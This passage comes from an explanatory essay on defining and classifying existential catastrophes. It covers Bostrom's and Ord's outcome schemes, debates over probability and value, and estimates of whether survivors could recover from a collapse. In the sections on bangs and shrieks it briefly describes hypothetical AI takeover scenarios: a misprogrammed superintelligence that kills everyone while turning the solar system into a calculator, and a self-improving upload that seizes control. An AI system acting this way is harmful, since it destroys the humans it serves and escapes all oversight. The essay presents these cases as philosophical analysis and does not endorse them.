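MacAskill (2025) raises a related concern in *Better Futures*, that humanity could avoid every near-term catastrophe and still fall far short of what is possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord read Bostrom's definition as comparing outcomes with the most optimistic future, so that failing to achieve something wonderful counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to name the wonderful event separately. They call it an "existential eucatastrophe", borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale, and they call the chance of one "existential hope". The origin of life was probably an example,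 because it may have greatly increased the expected value of the Earth's future. The recovery in the war example is another.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord suggest that people who prepare society for whatever comes are pursuing existential hope, while people who tackle specific threats are reducing existential risk. Greaves doubts that the two can be separated so neatly. Suppose a project would make the future worth 100 if it succeeded and 10 if it failed. If success and failure are equally likely, the expected value is 55. Success would add 45 and failure would subtract 45, so anyone who improves the odds is both increasing hope and reducing risk. The two differ when one result is nearly certain. If the probability of success is already 98%, the expected value is 98.2. Success would then add less than 2, but failure would still destroy about 90% of that value.

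### Which probabilities to use

An expected value depends on probabilities, and people who know different things will assign different ones. Greaves prefers evidential probabilities, which are roughly the degrees of belief that someone's evidence supports.

A sudden fall in people's estimates of the future's expected value is not a reliable sign of when a catastrophe occurs. Extinction leaves nobody to revise an estimate. Greaves also imagines a dictatorship that uses advanced AI to make its rule permanent but keeps this secret. The public reasonably hopes to overthrow it and puts the chance that it is permanent at, say, 5%. When people discover the truth years later, they raise that figure to nearly 100% and their estimate of the future's expected value collapses, but the catastrophe happened at the takeover.

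Greaves handles this case with an operation called counterfactual imaging. Ordinary conditioning tells you what to believe once you learn that an event has happened. With imaging, you ask what would follow if the event were to happen, and change only the probabilities of things it would cause. Discovering the regime's secret does not cause the regime to be permanent, so under imaging the chance of permanence stays at 5% and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

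Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities, which also give the right answer about the secret regime, since its real chance of falling was tiny from the start. But it is hard to say what these probabilities are. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1, and no event changes the expected value. The probabilities would have to come from a coarser description of the world, like the one President Kennedy relied on when he put the chance of war in the Cuban Missile Crisis "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves doesn't know which level of description is right, and so leans towards evidential probabilities.

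The choice can change whether the collapse counts as existential. Suppose a hidden store of seeds, tools and manuals made recovery almost certain, but no survivor knew about it. The war destroyed 90% of the expected value based on the survivors' evidence, but almost none based on the objective chances.

Evidential probabilities raise a separate problem for past catastrophes. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over that year, their evidence in 2023 already includes the takeover, so it makes no further difference to the expected value. One answer is to judge an event by the evidence people had before it happened.

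### Who counts as humanity

Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, and a footnote explains "intelligent" as capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. By this definition, humanity would survive even if *Homo sapiens* went extinct because our descendants had evolved, or altered themselves, until they could no longer interbreed with people like us. Bostrom sees no reason to think that the biologist's concept of a species picks out what we have reason to value. He adds that permanently ruling out any such transformation might itself be an existential catastrophe. That claim depends on how good the transformed life would be, and a person can reject it while accepting his view of species.

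Greaves gives nearly the same definition but adds that the life must be sentient, meaning capable of feeling. The life can be anywhere, so an empty Earth would not be an existential catastrophe if people had settled comfortably on other planets.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, argues that neither the narrow nor the broad meaning of "humanity" works. If it means *Homo sapiens*, then our species' gradual evolution over millions of years into a wiser, kinder one would be an existential catastrophe, even though it seems like a good outcome. Torres calls this the problem of good extinction. Bostrom's broader meaning avoids it but leads to a problem of bad extinction. Suppose engineers upload the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies become superintelligent, kill every human being, settle the cosmos and live happily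 from then on. Under Bostrom's meaning, this would not be an existential catastrophe, because Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and flourished.

Torres was working from the 2002 definition, and the later wording helps a little. If the fanatics' civilisation is much worse than what humans might have achieved, they have destroyed the potential for *desirable* development. If it is just as good, then on the impersonal view no future value has been lost, but the fanatics have still murdered billions of people. Those people matter as individuals, whatever their species, so denying that species membership has value does not excuse killing them. Someone who finds this answer inadequate probably thinks that the survival of our own line matters in itself, which Bostrom's definition does not take into account.

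Torres's own solution defines the group at risk as "either our current population or any future population that we care about". This definition classifies both cases as expected. However, it makes whether an event is an existential catastrophe depend on who "we" are, since a transhumanist may care about successors whom other people do not care about. Torres offers the definition only as a starting point.

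The species could also survive but lose most of what people value in it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that spreads around the world and removes everyone's ability to reason. Billions of people go on living, but without complex language, art or science. By Bostrom's footnote, this would count as the extinction of humanity. In another of her cases, a disaster leaves one man and one woman who can feed themselves but can't rebuild the population. She doubts that anyone who worries about existential risk would be comforted to hear that "a few happy people survived".

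### How much loss, and how fast

None of the definitions gives a number for how much must be lost. Convergence Analysis would add "the vast majority" to Ord's definition and call smaller lasting losses "non-existential trajectory changes". It warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant. If the future could be as large as Bostrom believes, permanently losing a third of its value would be far worse than any disaster in history, yet would fall below every threshold mentioned so far. The blog post *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that such terms push people towards rules of thumb and away from calculating expected values.

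With a threshold, whether a catastrophe counts as existential also depends on how you divide history into events. Two wars that each destroy 30% of the remaining expected value leave 49% of the original. Together they pass a threshold of 50%, though neither does alone. It would take seven such wars to pass a threshold of 90%.

The same is true of a slow decline, which may contain no single event recognizable as a catastrophe. One of the versions Greaves considers, based on objective probabilities, would include it, because it compares the expected value at two dates, which can be far apart. Ord places the catastrophe at the point of no return. He writes that climate change might bring a disaster long after this century, but that the existential catastrophe would happen when people's actions made that disaster all but unavoidable. He compares such quiet losses to parents choosing not to educate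 their child, which causes no immediate suffering but may ruin the child's later life.

Some papers on AI distinguish existential risks by speed. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) separates decisive risks from accumulative ones, and its definition of existential risk includes any "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) estimates the probability of gradual, permanent disempowerment separately from that of a sudden catastrophe. Separate estimates make sense even if both outcomes count as existential, because they may come about in different ways and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

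A loss can also be enormous but brief. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people, tortures them all their lives and then dies, after which the world returns to normal. This could destroy as much expected value as extinction. Greaves admits that the case is unrealistic, but her preferred definition excludes it by requiring a permanent loss. She must mean a loss that, on the evidence, lowers the expected value of the whole future. If any later recovery disqualified an event, the collapse with a 10% chance of recovery would again be excluded.

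Torres thinks "permanent" is too strong, because it excludes a catastrophe from which civilisation recovers only after millions or even billions of years. Bostrom would probably accept excluding a recovery that takes millions of years, since he calls a delay of several million years "brief" compared with the time available. A recovery that takes billions of years is harder to dismiss, at least for people who stay on Earth, which may be habitable for only about another billion.

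### Where value judgements come in

Bostrom's 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes based on technological maturity, which means productive power and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches it. Identifying either outcome requires no view about what makes a future good.

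To apply the other two classes, you have to know what is valuable. In flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". Whether a flaw is irremediable is a factual question about whether anyone could feasibly fix it, but "dismally" means that the civilisation achieves only a small part of the value it could have had. In subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them, so you have to know which prospects were good.

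Bostrom compares "existential risk" to "democracy" because applying either term can require a value judgment. A black hole clearly isn't a democracy, but some governments can't be classified without taking a position on what a democracy ought to be. Some flawed futures are as easy to classify as the black hole. For example, almost everyone would agree that a future in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and leaves powerful technology unused is an existential catastrophe.

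Because the first two classes are descriptive, they can include outcomes that are not bad. Bostrom accepts this and writes that being bad all things considered is "not part of the definition". Some philosophers think early extinction would be no great loss, or even good, either because they give much more weight to suffering than to happiness or because of what humans do to animals. Greaves points out that they could still regard a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe, but they would have to measure it against something other than extinction.

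Permanent stagnation is the more doubtful case. A society that stops developing technology for ever belongs to this class even if its people are content. Bostrom calls this a catastrophe because mature technology could support astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. His choice of technological maturity as the standard is also a value judgement. Torres mentions anarcho-primitivists, who might say that humanity would fulfil its potential by returning to hunting and gathering. *Democratising Risk* objects more generally that abstract and ambiguous definitions often mask moral assumptions.

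Cotton-Barratt and Ord have both suggested to Greaves that a purely descriptive definition might have advantages, for instance in scientific discussions where people avoid talking about values. She is not convinced, and notes that the only such definitions so far are those limited to extinction.

Bostrom himself responds by treating uncertainty about values as a further source of risk. He imagines a completely reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on what to ask for, they could choose a future that seemed best but turned out to be dismally flawed.

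## Classes of outcome: extinction, stagnation and flawed futures

Classifying existential risks by outcome separates a war that kills everyone from a future like the one in Bostrom's genie example, where people survive their disastrous wish and may never notice that anything has gone wrong. Bostrom published such classifications in 2002 and 2013, and Ord published another in 2020. All three treat sudden human extinction the same way, but they differ over futures in which intelligent life continues.

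### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom borrowed the names of his 2002 classes from the title of a book on general relativity by the philosopher John Earman and from T. S. Eliot's poem "The Hollow Men", in which the world ends "not with a bang but a whimper".

In a bang, a fairly sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life originating on Earth. In a crunch, human life continues but permanently loses the potential to develop into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a society of posthumans. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it realises only an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation arises but gradually and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have disappeared or survive only to a minuscule degree.

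Bostrom lists eleven bangs in rough order of probability. The third, after the misuse of nanotechnology and nuclear war, is the possibility that we are living in a computer simulation and that someone will switch it off. He argues that future civilisations may have enough computing power to run huge numbers of detailed simulations of people like their ancestors. If they run them, most minds like ours are simulated, and there is a significant chance that ours are too. He admits that this may look frivolous next to nuclear war, but thinks leaving it out would be dishonest until someone refutes the argument.

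Bostrom ranks badly programmed superintelligence fourth and engineered pathogens fifth. Australian researchers had recently tried to make a contraceptive virus for mice and accidentally produced a form of mousepox that killed all unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Accidents with nanotechnology are sixth and "something unforeseen" is seventh, ahead of physics experiments, natural disease, asteroids and runaway global warming. Bostrom left out supervolcanoes, supernovae and a gradual loss of human fertility because he thought them too unlikely to cause extinction.

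The first crunch on Bostrom's list is the exhaustion of natural resources, which might prevent the survivors of some other disaster from rebuilding. A world government or another static social order might also end technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. He also lists "dysgenic" pressures, a supposed long-run decline in inherited intelligence that he expected other developments to overtake. Another crunch, "technological arrest", happens if becoming posthuman proves too difficult. He thought a crunch much less probable than a bang, but wrote that crunches would deserve closer attention if technological and economic development slowed substantially.

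Recognising a shriek requires knowing what is desirable, but Bostrom thinks some scenarios would qualify on most reasonable views. He lists a takeover by a single upload first. In this scenario, engineers learn to copy a human mind into a computer before anyone builds human-level artificial intelligence. The upload makes itself more intelligent, which makes it better at improving itself further. If this happens suddenly, one mind becomes superhuman while everyone else stays roughly as they were. It could then stop anyone else from uploading and arrange the posthuman world to suit itself. Lower on the list are a flawed superintelligence and a repressive world regime, perhaps run by the small group that controls the first superintelligence. Bostrom says that shrieks have "substantial probability" but does not rank them against bangs.

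Bostrom names only two whimpers. One is the erosion of our values by evolution, which he considers important for long-term strategy. The other is destruction by a hostile alien civilisation, which he leaves to future generations because nobody can do anything about it now. The aliens might destroy us as completely as any bang would, but he counts this as a whimper because our civilisation would probably have spread so far through space by then that the conquest would take a long time.

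### Why superintelligence appears twice

A badly programmed superintelligence can be either a bang or a shriek, because the scheme sorts risks by the world that results and the same programming mistake could have different results. The outcome is a bang if the machine annihilates humankind. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. The outcome is a shriek if the machine takes over and puts its faulty goals into effect in a posthuman world.

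The line between bangs and shrieks is less clear than it looks from the lists. A bang requires the extinction of intelligent life from Earth, but the giant calculator, a machine that can dismantle the solar system, is itself intelligent and comes from Earth. In a note on the crunches, Bostrom considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely, and decides that this would be a shriek unless the machine was too limited to count as a form of posthumanity. By the same reasoning, the giant calculator is a shriek, even though it has killed everyone. Classifying it as a bang would require denying that such a machine is intelligent life, and nothing in the 2002 definition supports that.

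Because Bostrom lists superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks, its fourth place among the bangs reflects only the chance that it causes extinction. He gives no figure for bangs and shrieks together. Ord's figure for AI, the highest he gave any hazard, covers every kind of existential catastrophe. Comparing Bostrom's fourth place with Ord's first place therefore exaggerates how far the two disagree.

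### The evolutionary whimper

Bostrom describes how values could erode in an eleven-step appendix, which he calls a "suggestive narrative" and not a rigorous proof. The evolution of simple replicators into human beings is weak evidence that evolution tends towards things we value, because it is a single case and only creatures capable of wondering about it could have observed it. Human evolution is now too slow to notice because each generation takes at least about fifteen years. Uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly if they had the resources, and could redesign themselves without waiting for competitors to replace them. Selection could therefore change a posthuman population very quickly.

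Evolution would favour whatever was most productive, which might not be what we care about. Bostrom uses "hobbyists" for beings who spend some of their resources on worthwhile but unproductive things. Humans play, presumably because play was useful to their ancestors. In a different environment, the useful activities might be ones we see no value in, and might not involve consciousness.

Hobbyists could lose the competition by falling behind their rivals or by dying out. Suppose, for illustration, that they start with 99% of all resources and increase their holdings by 1% a year, while their more single-minded rivals manage 2%. The two groups are equal after about 470 years, and after 1,000 years the hobbyists own about 0.5% of the total, though they are about 21,000 times richer than when they started. If property rights are secure, the hobbyists only lose share, and Bostrom would call this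 a whimper only if the rest of the universe's resources were wasted on a large enough scale. Without secure property rights, their rivals can take what they have, and the hobbyists die out.

Bostrom considers changing what selection rewards, for example by taxing everyone who is not a hobbyist. This remedy fails if some societies refuse to take part, because they will outcompete the rest. He concludes that it may require a "singleton", meaning only one independent agent at the highest level of organisation. A singleton could be a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence, and it could contain great diversity.

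In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Assadi gives the spread of farming as a historical precedent. Early farmers were less well fed and more diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land supported more people, so they tended to win conflicts over territory. Over thousands of years farming spread to nearly everyone, although most people would probably not have chosen it.

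Many countries keep practices that put them at a competitive disadvantage, which seems to count against the prediction. Assadi replies that present conditions may be unusual. Most people now live far above subsistence and can tolerate some inefficiency, and technology changes too fast for selection to establish the practices best suited to any one stage of it. Both conditions could end if growth reached its limits.

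It is less clear that the hobbyists must lose. Assadi notes that they could compete as hard as anyone for a time and turn to what they value once they were safe. That would work only if defence eventually became much easier than attack, as it was in effect for hunter-gatherers on remote islands before ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will completely separate groups of galaxies, which might give some civilisations the same protection if they were willing to wait that long.

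Assadi argues that three things could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government (W), strong coordination between many powers (M), or a strong advantage for defence (D). If competition is bound to prevail without any of them, then

$$P(\text{evolutionary future}) \ge P(\text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } M \mid \text{no } W)\,P(\text{no } D \mid \text{no } W \text{ or } M)$$

Someone who gives each safeguard a 50% chance, supposing the ones before it are absent, has to put the probability at 12.5% or more. To get that minimum below 1%, they would have to give each safeguard a chance of nearly 80%. These figures are examples, since Assadi offers no estimates, and they assume that humanity does not go extinct first.

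This is also not the probability of a whimper, because an unchosen future need not be bad. Assadi thinks such a future could well be an existential catastrophe if the best possible future is vastly better than a merely good one, since there is no reason to expect the fittest way of life to be the best. The political scientist Allan Dafoe calls this risk "value erosion". A world government would restrain competition, but it would also make a permanent global tyranny easier to establish, so reducing the risk of a whimper could increase the risk of a crunch or a shriek.

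### Technological maturity as the yardstick

Bostrom's 2002 definitions of crunches, shrieks and whimpers all mention posthumanity. A critic writing in Public Seminar (2026) describes existential risk as a whole as a category for threats to humanity's development into the posthumanity that transhumanists imagined. The critic quotes the phrase "potential of humankind to develop", which comes from the definition of a crunch. The critic is right about most of the 2002 scheme, but Bostrom's definition of a bang and his general definition of existential risk don't mention posthumanity.

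In 2013 Bostrom replaced posthumanity with technological maturity, the stage at which a civilisation has nearly as much productive power and control over nature as is feasible. He expects that a mature civilisation could settle space using self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, and create emulations of human brains and wholly artificial minds. A civilisation counts as mature if it could develop and use these technologies quickly and easily, even if it chooses not to.

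The change affects how some cases are classified. A civilisation that could make its members posthuman but has resolved never to do so fails the 2002 test for posthumanity, and if the decision is irreversible, it looks like a crunch. Under the 2013 classification, the same civilisation counts as mature, and whether this outcome is a catastrophe depends on how much value it gives up. Technological arrest largely disappears as a separate risk, because if becoming posthuman is too difficult ever to achieve, it is not part of the feasible maximum, and a civilisation can be mature without it.

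Technological maturity is also a more useful dividing line in time than becoming posthuman. A civilisation that has reached maturity has few dangerous technologies left to discover and can deal with most threats, so its long-term prospects may depend largely on its condition when it gets there. Posthumans with very long lives and enhanced minds could still have most of their dangerous inventions ahead of them.

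The four classes in Bostrom's 2013 scheme are human extinction, permanent stagnation, flawed realization and subsequent ruination. Extinction in this scheme can be gradual, whereas the 2002 scheme had no obvious place for a human population that dwindled to nothing over thousands of years. Such a decline was too slow for a bang, a crunch required human life to continue, and a whimper required a posthuman civilisation to have arisen. Bostrom also noted in 2002 that his definition of a bang assumed that being alive is not worse than not existing, an assumption he dropped in 2013.

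Permanent stagnation takes three forms. In unrecovered collapse, civilisation loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above where it is today but far below technological maturity. In recurrent collapse, civilisation falls and recovers in an endless cycle. Bostrom finds it hard to see how such a cycle could go on for ever, because some generation would probably break out of it, either by advancing beyond it or by failing to recover.

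Flawed realization takes two forms. Bostrom calls a realization "unconsummated" if humanity never puts its mature technology to good use. There might be no conscious beings to enjoy the wealth, or vast numbers of minds that are much less happy than they could be. An "ephemeral" realization starts well but is bound to degenerate. Humanity might reach maturity divided into factions that can never reunite, and their competition might then destroy what they had achieved.

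Subsequent ruination also starts well, but the later decline is not inevitable from the start. Bostrom includes it mainly for completeness, since the only way to influence it now is to help humanity reach maturity in good condition. He thinks it may be very improbable, because a civilisation with many self-sufficient space colonies could survive the loss of any one planet and would have superintelligent advice about dangers. The main threat might come from aliens or, if the civilisation was in a simulation, from whoever was running it.

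### Ord's three kinds of lock-in

Ord starts from the idea that losing our potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures", and classifies catastrophes by the kind of future that is locked in. These are a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecovered collapse), and a world where civilisation is intact but fixed in a terrible form, "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia).

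He then divides dystopias by who wants them. According to an entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, a dystopia is undesired if none of the people living under it want it, enforced if some do, and desired if most do. George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the familiar example of an enforced dystopia, and the entry suggests that North Korea may be a local one.

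An undesired dystopia is harder to imagine, because it is not obvious why anyone would maintain a world that everyone hates. The entry borrows an example from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a society has two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Nobody wants this, but each person obeys to avoid being killed, and the society has no way to abandon the rules together.

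In a desired dystopia, people are mistaken about what is valuable. Convergence Analysis quotes Ord's examples: a world that never recognises some important form of injustice, a world with a single fundamentalist religion fixed in place, and a world whose people deliberately replaced themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that can't feel.

The table matches the three schemes as closely as their definitions allow.

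| What happens | Bostrom, 2002 | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out suddenly, before maturity | Bang | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Humanity dies out slowly, before maturity | No clear class | Human extinction | Extinction |
| Civilisation falls and never recovers | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) | Unrecovered collapse |
| Civilisation falls and recovers for ever | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) | No clear class |
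| Progress stops far below maturity | Crunch | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) | Dystopia, if most value is lost |
| Advanced civilisation achieves little of value from the start | Shriek | Flawed realization (unconsummated) | Dystopia |
| Advanced civilisation starts well but is bound to decay | Whimper | Flawed realization (ephemeral) | Dystopia or extinction, depending on how it ends |
| Advanced civilisation with good prospects is later ruined | Whimper, if gradual | Subsequent ruination | Any of the three, depending on how it ends |

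"Advanced" means posthuman in the 2002 column and technologically mature in the 2013 column, so the matches in the last three rows are approximate.

### Five scenarios

The same engineered pandemic could belong to different classes depending on its outcome. If it kills everyone, it is a bang in the 2002 scheme and extinction in the two later ones. If it leaves a few thousand survivors whose descendants never rebuild, it is a crunch in the 2002 scheme and an unrecovered collapse in the others. In an interview with the writer Andy Fitch, Ord described a future of this kind, in which a ruined environment reduces people "forever to the status of foragers". If the descendants do rebuild, the pandemic was a global catastrophe but probably falls outside all three schemes.

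Ord classifies a stable world tyranny as an enforced dystopia, whatever technology it has, and described it to Fitch as "a world in chains". Bostrom's classes depend on the technology. In his 2002 classification, the tyranny is a crunch if it stops people from becoming posthuman and a shriek if it governs a posthuman world. In his 2013 classification, it is plateauing if it freezes technology far below maturity, and unconsummated realization if it has mature technology and uses it badly. The difference may not matter much to the tyranny's subjects, but it matters more to someone trying to prevent the tyranny, because a regime that depends on superintelligence is a different problem from one that depends on police and cameras.

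Bostrom gives a world of wealthy machines without consciousness as an example of unconsummated realization. This could happen if people handed more and more work to uploads or AI systems and computers turned out to be incapable of consciousness. The EA Forum entry adds that competition might eliminate consciousness even if computers could have it, since machines might work more efficiently with explicitly stated goals than with feelings of pleasure and pain. In the 2002 scheme, a gradual loss of this kind is a whimper, while a takeover by machines that already lacked consciousness would be a shriek.

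Ord calls the deliberate replacement of humans by unfeeling machines a desired dystopia, but the result also fits his description of extinction, a world without humans. The people who wanted the replacement are gone, and it is doubtful whether machines without experience can desire anything in the relevant sense. If humanity has to be sentient, as Greaves proposes, extinction is the better description. The EA Forum entry also points out that under moral views focused on preventing suffering, this world might not be a catastrophe, since nobody in it suffers.

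A society that contentedly stops developing, and can never start again, is a crunch in the 2002 scheme and plateauing in the 2013 one. Ord's view that locking in the present state of civilisation could be an existential catastrophe would make it a desired dystopia. But he describes a dystopia as a "terrible form" of civilisation with "little or no value", and a peaceful, comfortable society does not fit that description unless value is measured against the best that humanity could have done. The EA Forum entry measures it that way for classical utilitarians, for whom even a world where everyone lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries might be a dystopia. Unlike most disagreements between the schemes, which are about labels, this one is about whether anything terrible has happened.

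In a colonisation race, civilisations or their machines spread through space as fast as possible and use up its resources to stay ahead of their rivals. Bostrom cites an argument by the economist Robin Hanson that selection would favour colonists who used everything they had to send out more colonists. Bostrom classed this outcome as a whimper in 2002 and as a possible cause of ephemeral realization in 2013. If humanity had reached maturity with a real chance of preventing the race and later failed to, the outcome would instead be subsequent ruination. Someone living through the early stages might be unable to tell which category applied.

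In Ord's scheme, the race is an undesired dystopia, at least at first. Each group would prefer that everyone slowed down, but any group that slowed down alone would fall behind. Assadi's account suggests that this could change, because competition can alter what the competitors want. If the only colonists to survive are those that want nothing except to spread, the dystopia becomes one its inhabitants desire, although the waste is as great as before.

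### What the outcome leaves out

One virus can lead to extinction, permanent collapse or a disaster from which people recover, so knowing the class of outcome is little help in deciding what to do. Someone trying to prevent extinction still needs to know whether to spend money on vaccines, arms control or the design of AI systems. The classes are more useful for checking that an estimate is complete. A forecaster who asks only whether a technology could kill everyone will leave out the tyrannies and wasted futures it might also produce.

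Moral views differ sharply on how bad each outcome is, which the classes do not measure. *The Precipice* discusses an asymmetry principle, according to which adding happy lives does not make the world better but adding miserable lives makes it worse. The essay *Why I think The Precipice might understate the significance of population ethics* argues that someone who accepts this principle might see little reason to prevent an unrecovered collapse if the survivors' lives were worth living. The same person could still think it very important to prevent a dystopia full of suffering. For someone who values all future lives equally, the collapse might be almost as bad as extinction.

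Some of the largest influences on existential risk are events that make other catastrophes more likely. Ord told Fitch that ruling out war between great powers would remove perhaps a tenth of the existential risk over the coming century. Such a war might not itself destroy humanity's potential, but it could lead to more dangerous weapons, just as the Second World War led to the atomic bomb. Similarly, Ord thinks climate change poses a larger risk by straining relations between countries, and leaving them less prepared for other dangers, than by destroying humanity directly.

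## What could make a collapse or a lock-in permanent

There has never been a permanent global collapse or a permanent global tyranny. As Bostrom points out in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), every societal collapse in history was local, and other advanced societies continued where the failed one left off. Every tyranny so far has had foreign neighbours. Arguments about permanence therefore rely on rough calculations and guesses about future technology. They make a permanent collapse look less likely than many people assume, but are less reassuring about permanent tyranny.

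### Would anyone survive a collapse?

A collapse is permanent if the survivors die out before they rebuild, or if something stops them from ever rebuilding. In 2020 the researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimated the chance that a collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. By "collapse" she meant that the systems providing food, water, power, transport and government fail almost everywhere for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes, each starting from a world population of eight billion.

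| Deaths at the start | Survivors | Other damage | Rodriguez's view of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

Leftover food and supplies would last the survivors about one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm, fish or hunt, but they might not learn fast enough. The Franklin expedition, with more than a hundred well-equipped men, slowly died in the Arctic, where the Inuit had lived for thousands of years. But between one and two billion people already live by subsistence farming, and Rodriguez thinks enough of them would keep their land and tools that more than 50 million people would survive the mildest case.

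In the second case, a war between the United States and Russia might cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30°C but the Southern Hemisphere by only 5–10°C. The cooling would last ten years at most, and farming could probably continue in places like Australia and New Zealand. Rodriguez scales down an older fallout estimate to match today's smaller arsenals and calculates that lethal contamination would cover up to 7.5% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Billions of people could live in that area, but most of the hemisphere's land would not be lethally contaminated.

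She also uses a simple calculation. If there are n separate groups of survivors and each has a probability q of dying out, independently of the others, then

$$P(\text{extinction}) = q^n$$

Suppose that 8 million people survive and that every group, whatever its size, has a 99% chance of dying out. If the survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance that all the groups die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it is 45%, and with eight groups of a million it is 92%. Rodriguez finds the last two figures hard to believe because they depend on a city-sized population almost certainly failing to keep even a few hundred people alive.

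The calculation depends heavily on the groups being independent. If there is a 1% chance of a shock that wipes out all of them, such as a persistent engineered disease, the probability of extinction can't fall below 1% however many groups there are. For the 800 groups, that is about 30 times the original figure. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared shocks would make her figures too low. She also says she spent only two or three hours on her judgement about radiation and one hour on whether scattered survivors would find each other.

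That last question matters most in the third case. A population needs roughly 100 to 1,000 people to avoid dangerous inbreeding, but the 800,000 survivors might be living in bands of ten. Rodriguez calculates that if they were spread evenly over the world's land, a band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. Bands might also avoid each other, particularly after a biological war. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

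A catastrophe that ended farming everywhere would be harder to survive than any of these. People can make some food without plants, for example by growing microbes on carbon dioxide and hydrogen. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) reviews such methods and finds that small groups would struggle to use them after a collapse, because the methods need electricity and equipment that is hard to make or repair without modern supply chains.

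### Could the survivors rebuild?

Rodriguez's analysis does not cover survivors who live on for thousands of years without rebuilding. The literature review *how long until recovery after collapse* divides recovery into three stages: from hunting and gathering to early farming or herding, from there to a pre-industrial society, and then to industry. It treats the time needed for each stage as very uncertain. The stage at which survivors started would depend on how much they had lost.

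People with roughly our mental abilities have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but they took up farming only in the last 10,000 or so, during an unusually warm and stable period. If farming requires such a climate, survivors who lost that climate might have to wait a very long time for another chance to farm. However, unlike the first farmers, they would know that farming works, and they could collect grain that thousands of years of breeding had made far more productive than any wild plant. Those advantages would be greatest in the first few generations, before the seeds died and people forgot how to grow them.

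Industry's return after a collapse is more doubtful because industrialisation began only once, in Britain, and spread from there. Rome and imperial China had large trading networks and skilled engineers but no industrial revolution. To explain why Britain had one, some historians emphasise its cheap coal and expensive labour, and others its scientific culture. The more conditions had to coincide, the longer a second industrial revolution might take.

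The survivors would also lack the most accessible coal and oil, which earlier generations had burned. Slashdot's *Can Civilization Reboot Without Fossil Fuels?* quotes an essay by Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to restart civilisation. Dartnell thought that a slow recovery using renewable electricity and sustainably grown wood and crops "might be possible after all", but that it also might not be. Metal would be less of a problem, because the ruins of cities would contain large amounts that had already been refined.

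*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilisations that repeatedly collapse and recover, and treats both the extent and the speed of recovery as things people can improve in advance. It recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge, together with seed stores like the vault in Svalbard, which holds over a million samples. If a civilisation typically lasts 1,000 years and then takes 500 to recover, it is functioning two-thirds of the time, and halving the recovery time raises that to 80%. This calculation doesn't show whether a manual in a vault would halve the recovery time. Survivors would have to find it, read it and have enough spare food to act on it.

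None of these obstacles has to be absolute to make a collapse permanent. The survivors only have to die out before they overcome them. If the chance of recovering in any year is r and the chance of dying out is d, and both are small and constant, then the chance of recovering first is about

$$\frac{r}{r+d}$$

Suppose that recovery takes 10,000 years on average, so r is 1 in 10,000, and that d is 1 in 100,000. The survivors then have a 91% chance of recovering. If the lack of coal made recovery a hundred times slower, their chance would fall to 9%, even though recovery would still be possible.

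These numbers are only illustrative, but the second case looks too pessimistic. Going from the first farms to the first factories took about 10,000 years, and it is hard to see why people with ruins and books to learn from would need a million. The assumed extinction rate is also fairly high, since it would have given our species only about a 5% chance of lasting 300,000 years. A small surviving population would, however, be more fragile than the whole species was. Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion without the arithmetic in *The Future of Humanity*, where he finds it "hard to think of a plausible collapse" that people survive but can never recover from.

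### Why a cycle of collapse would probably end

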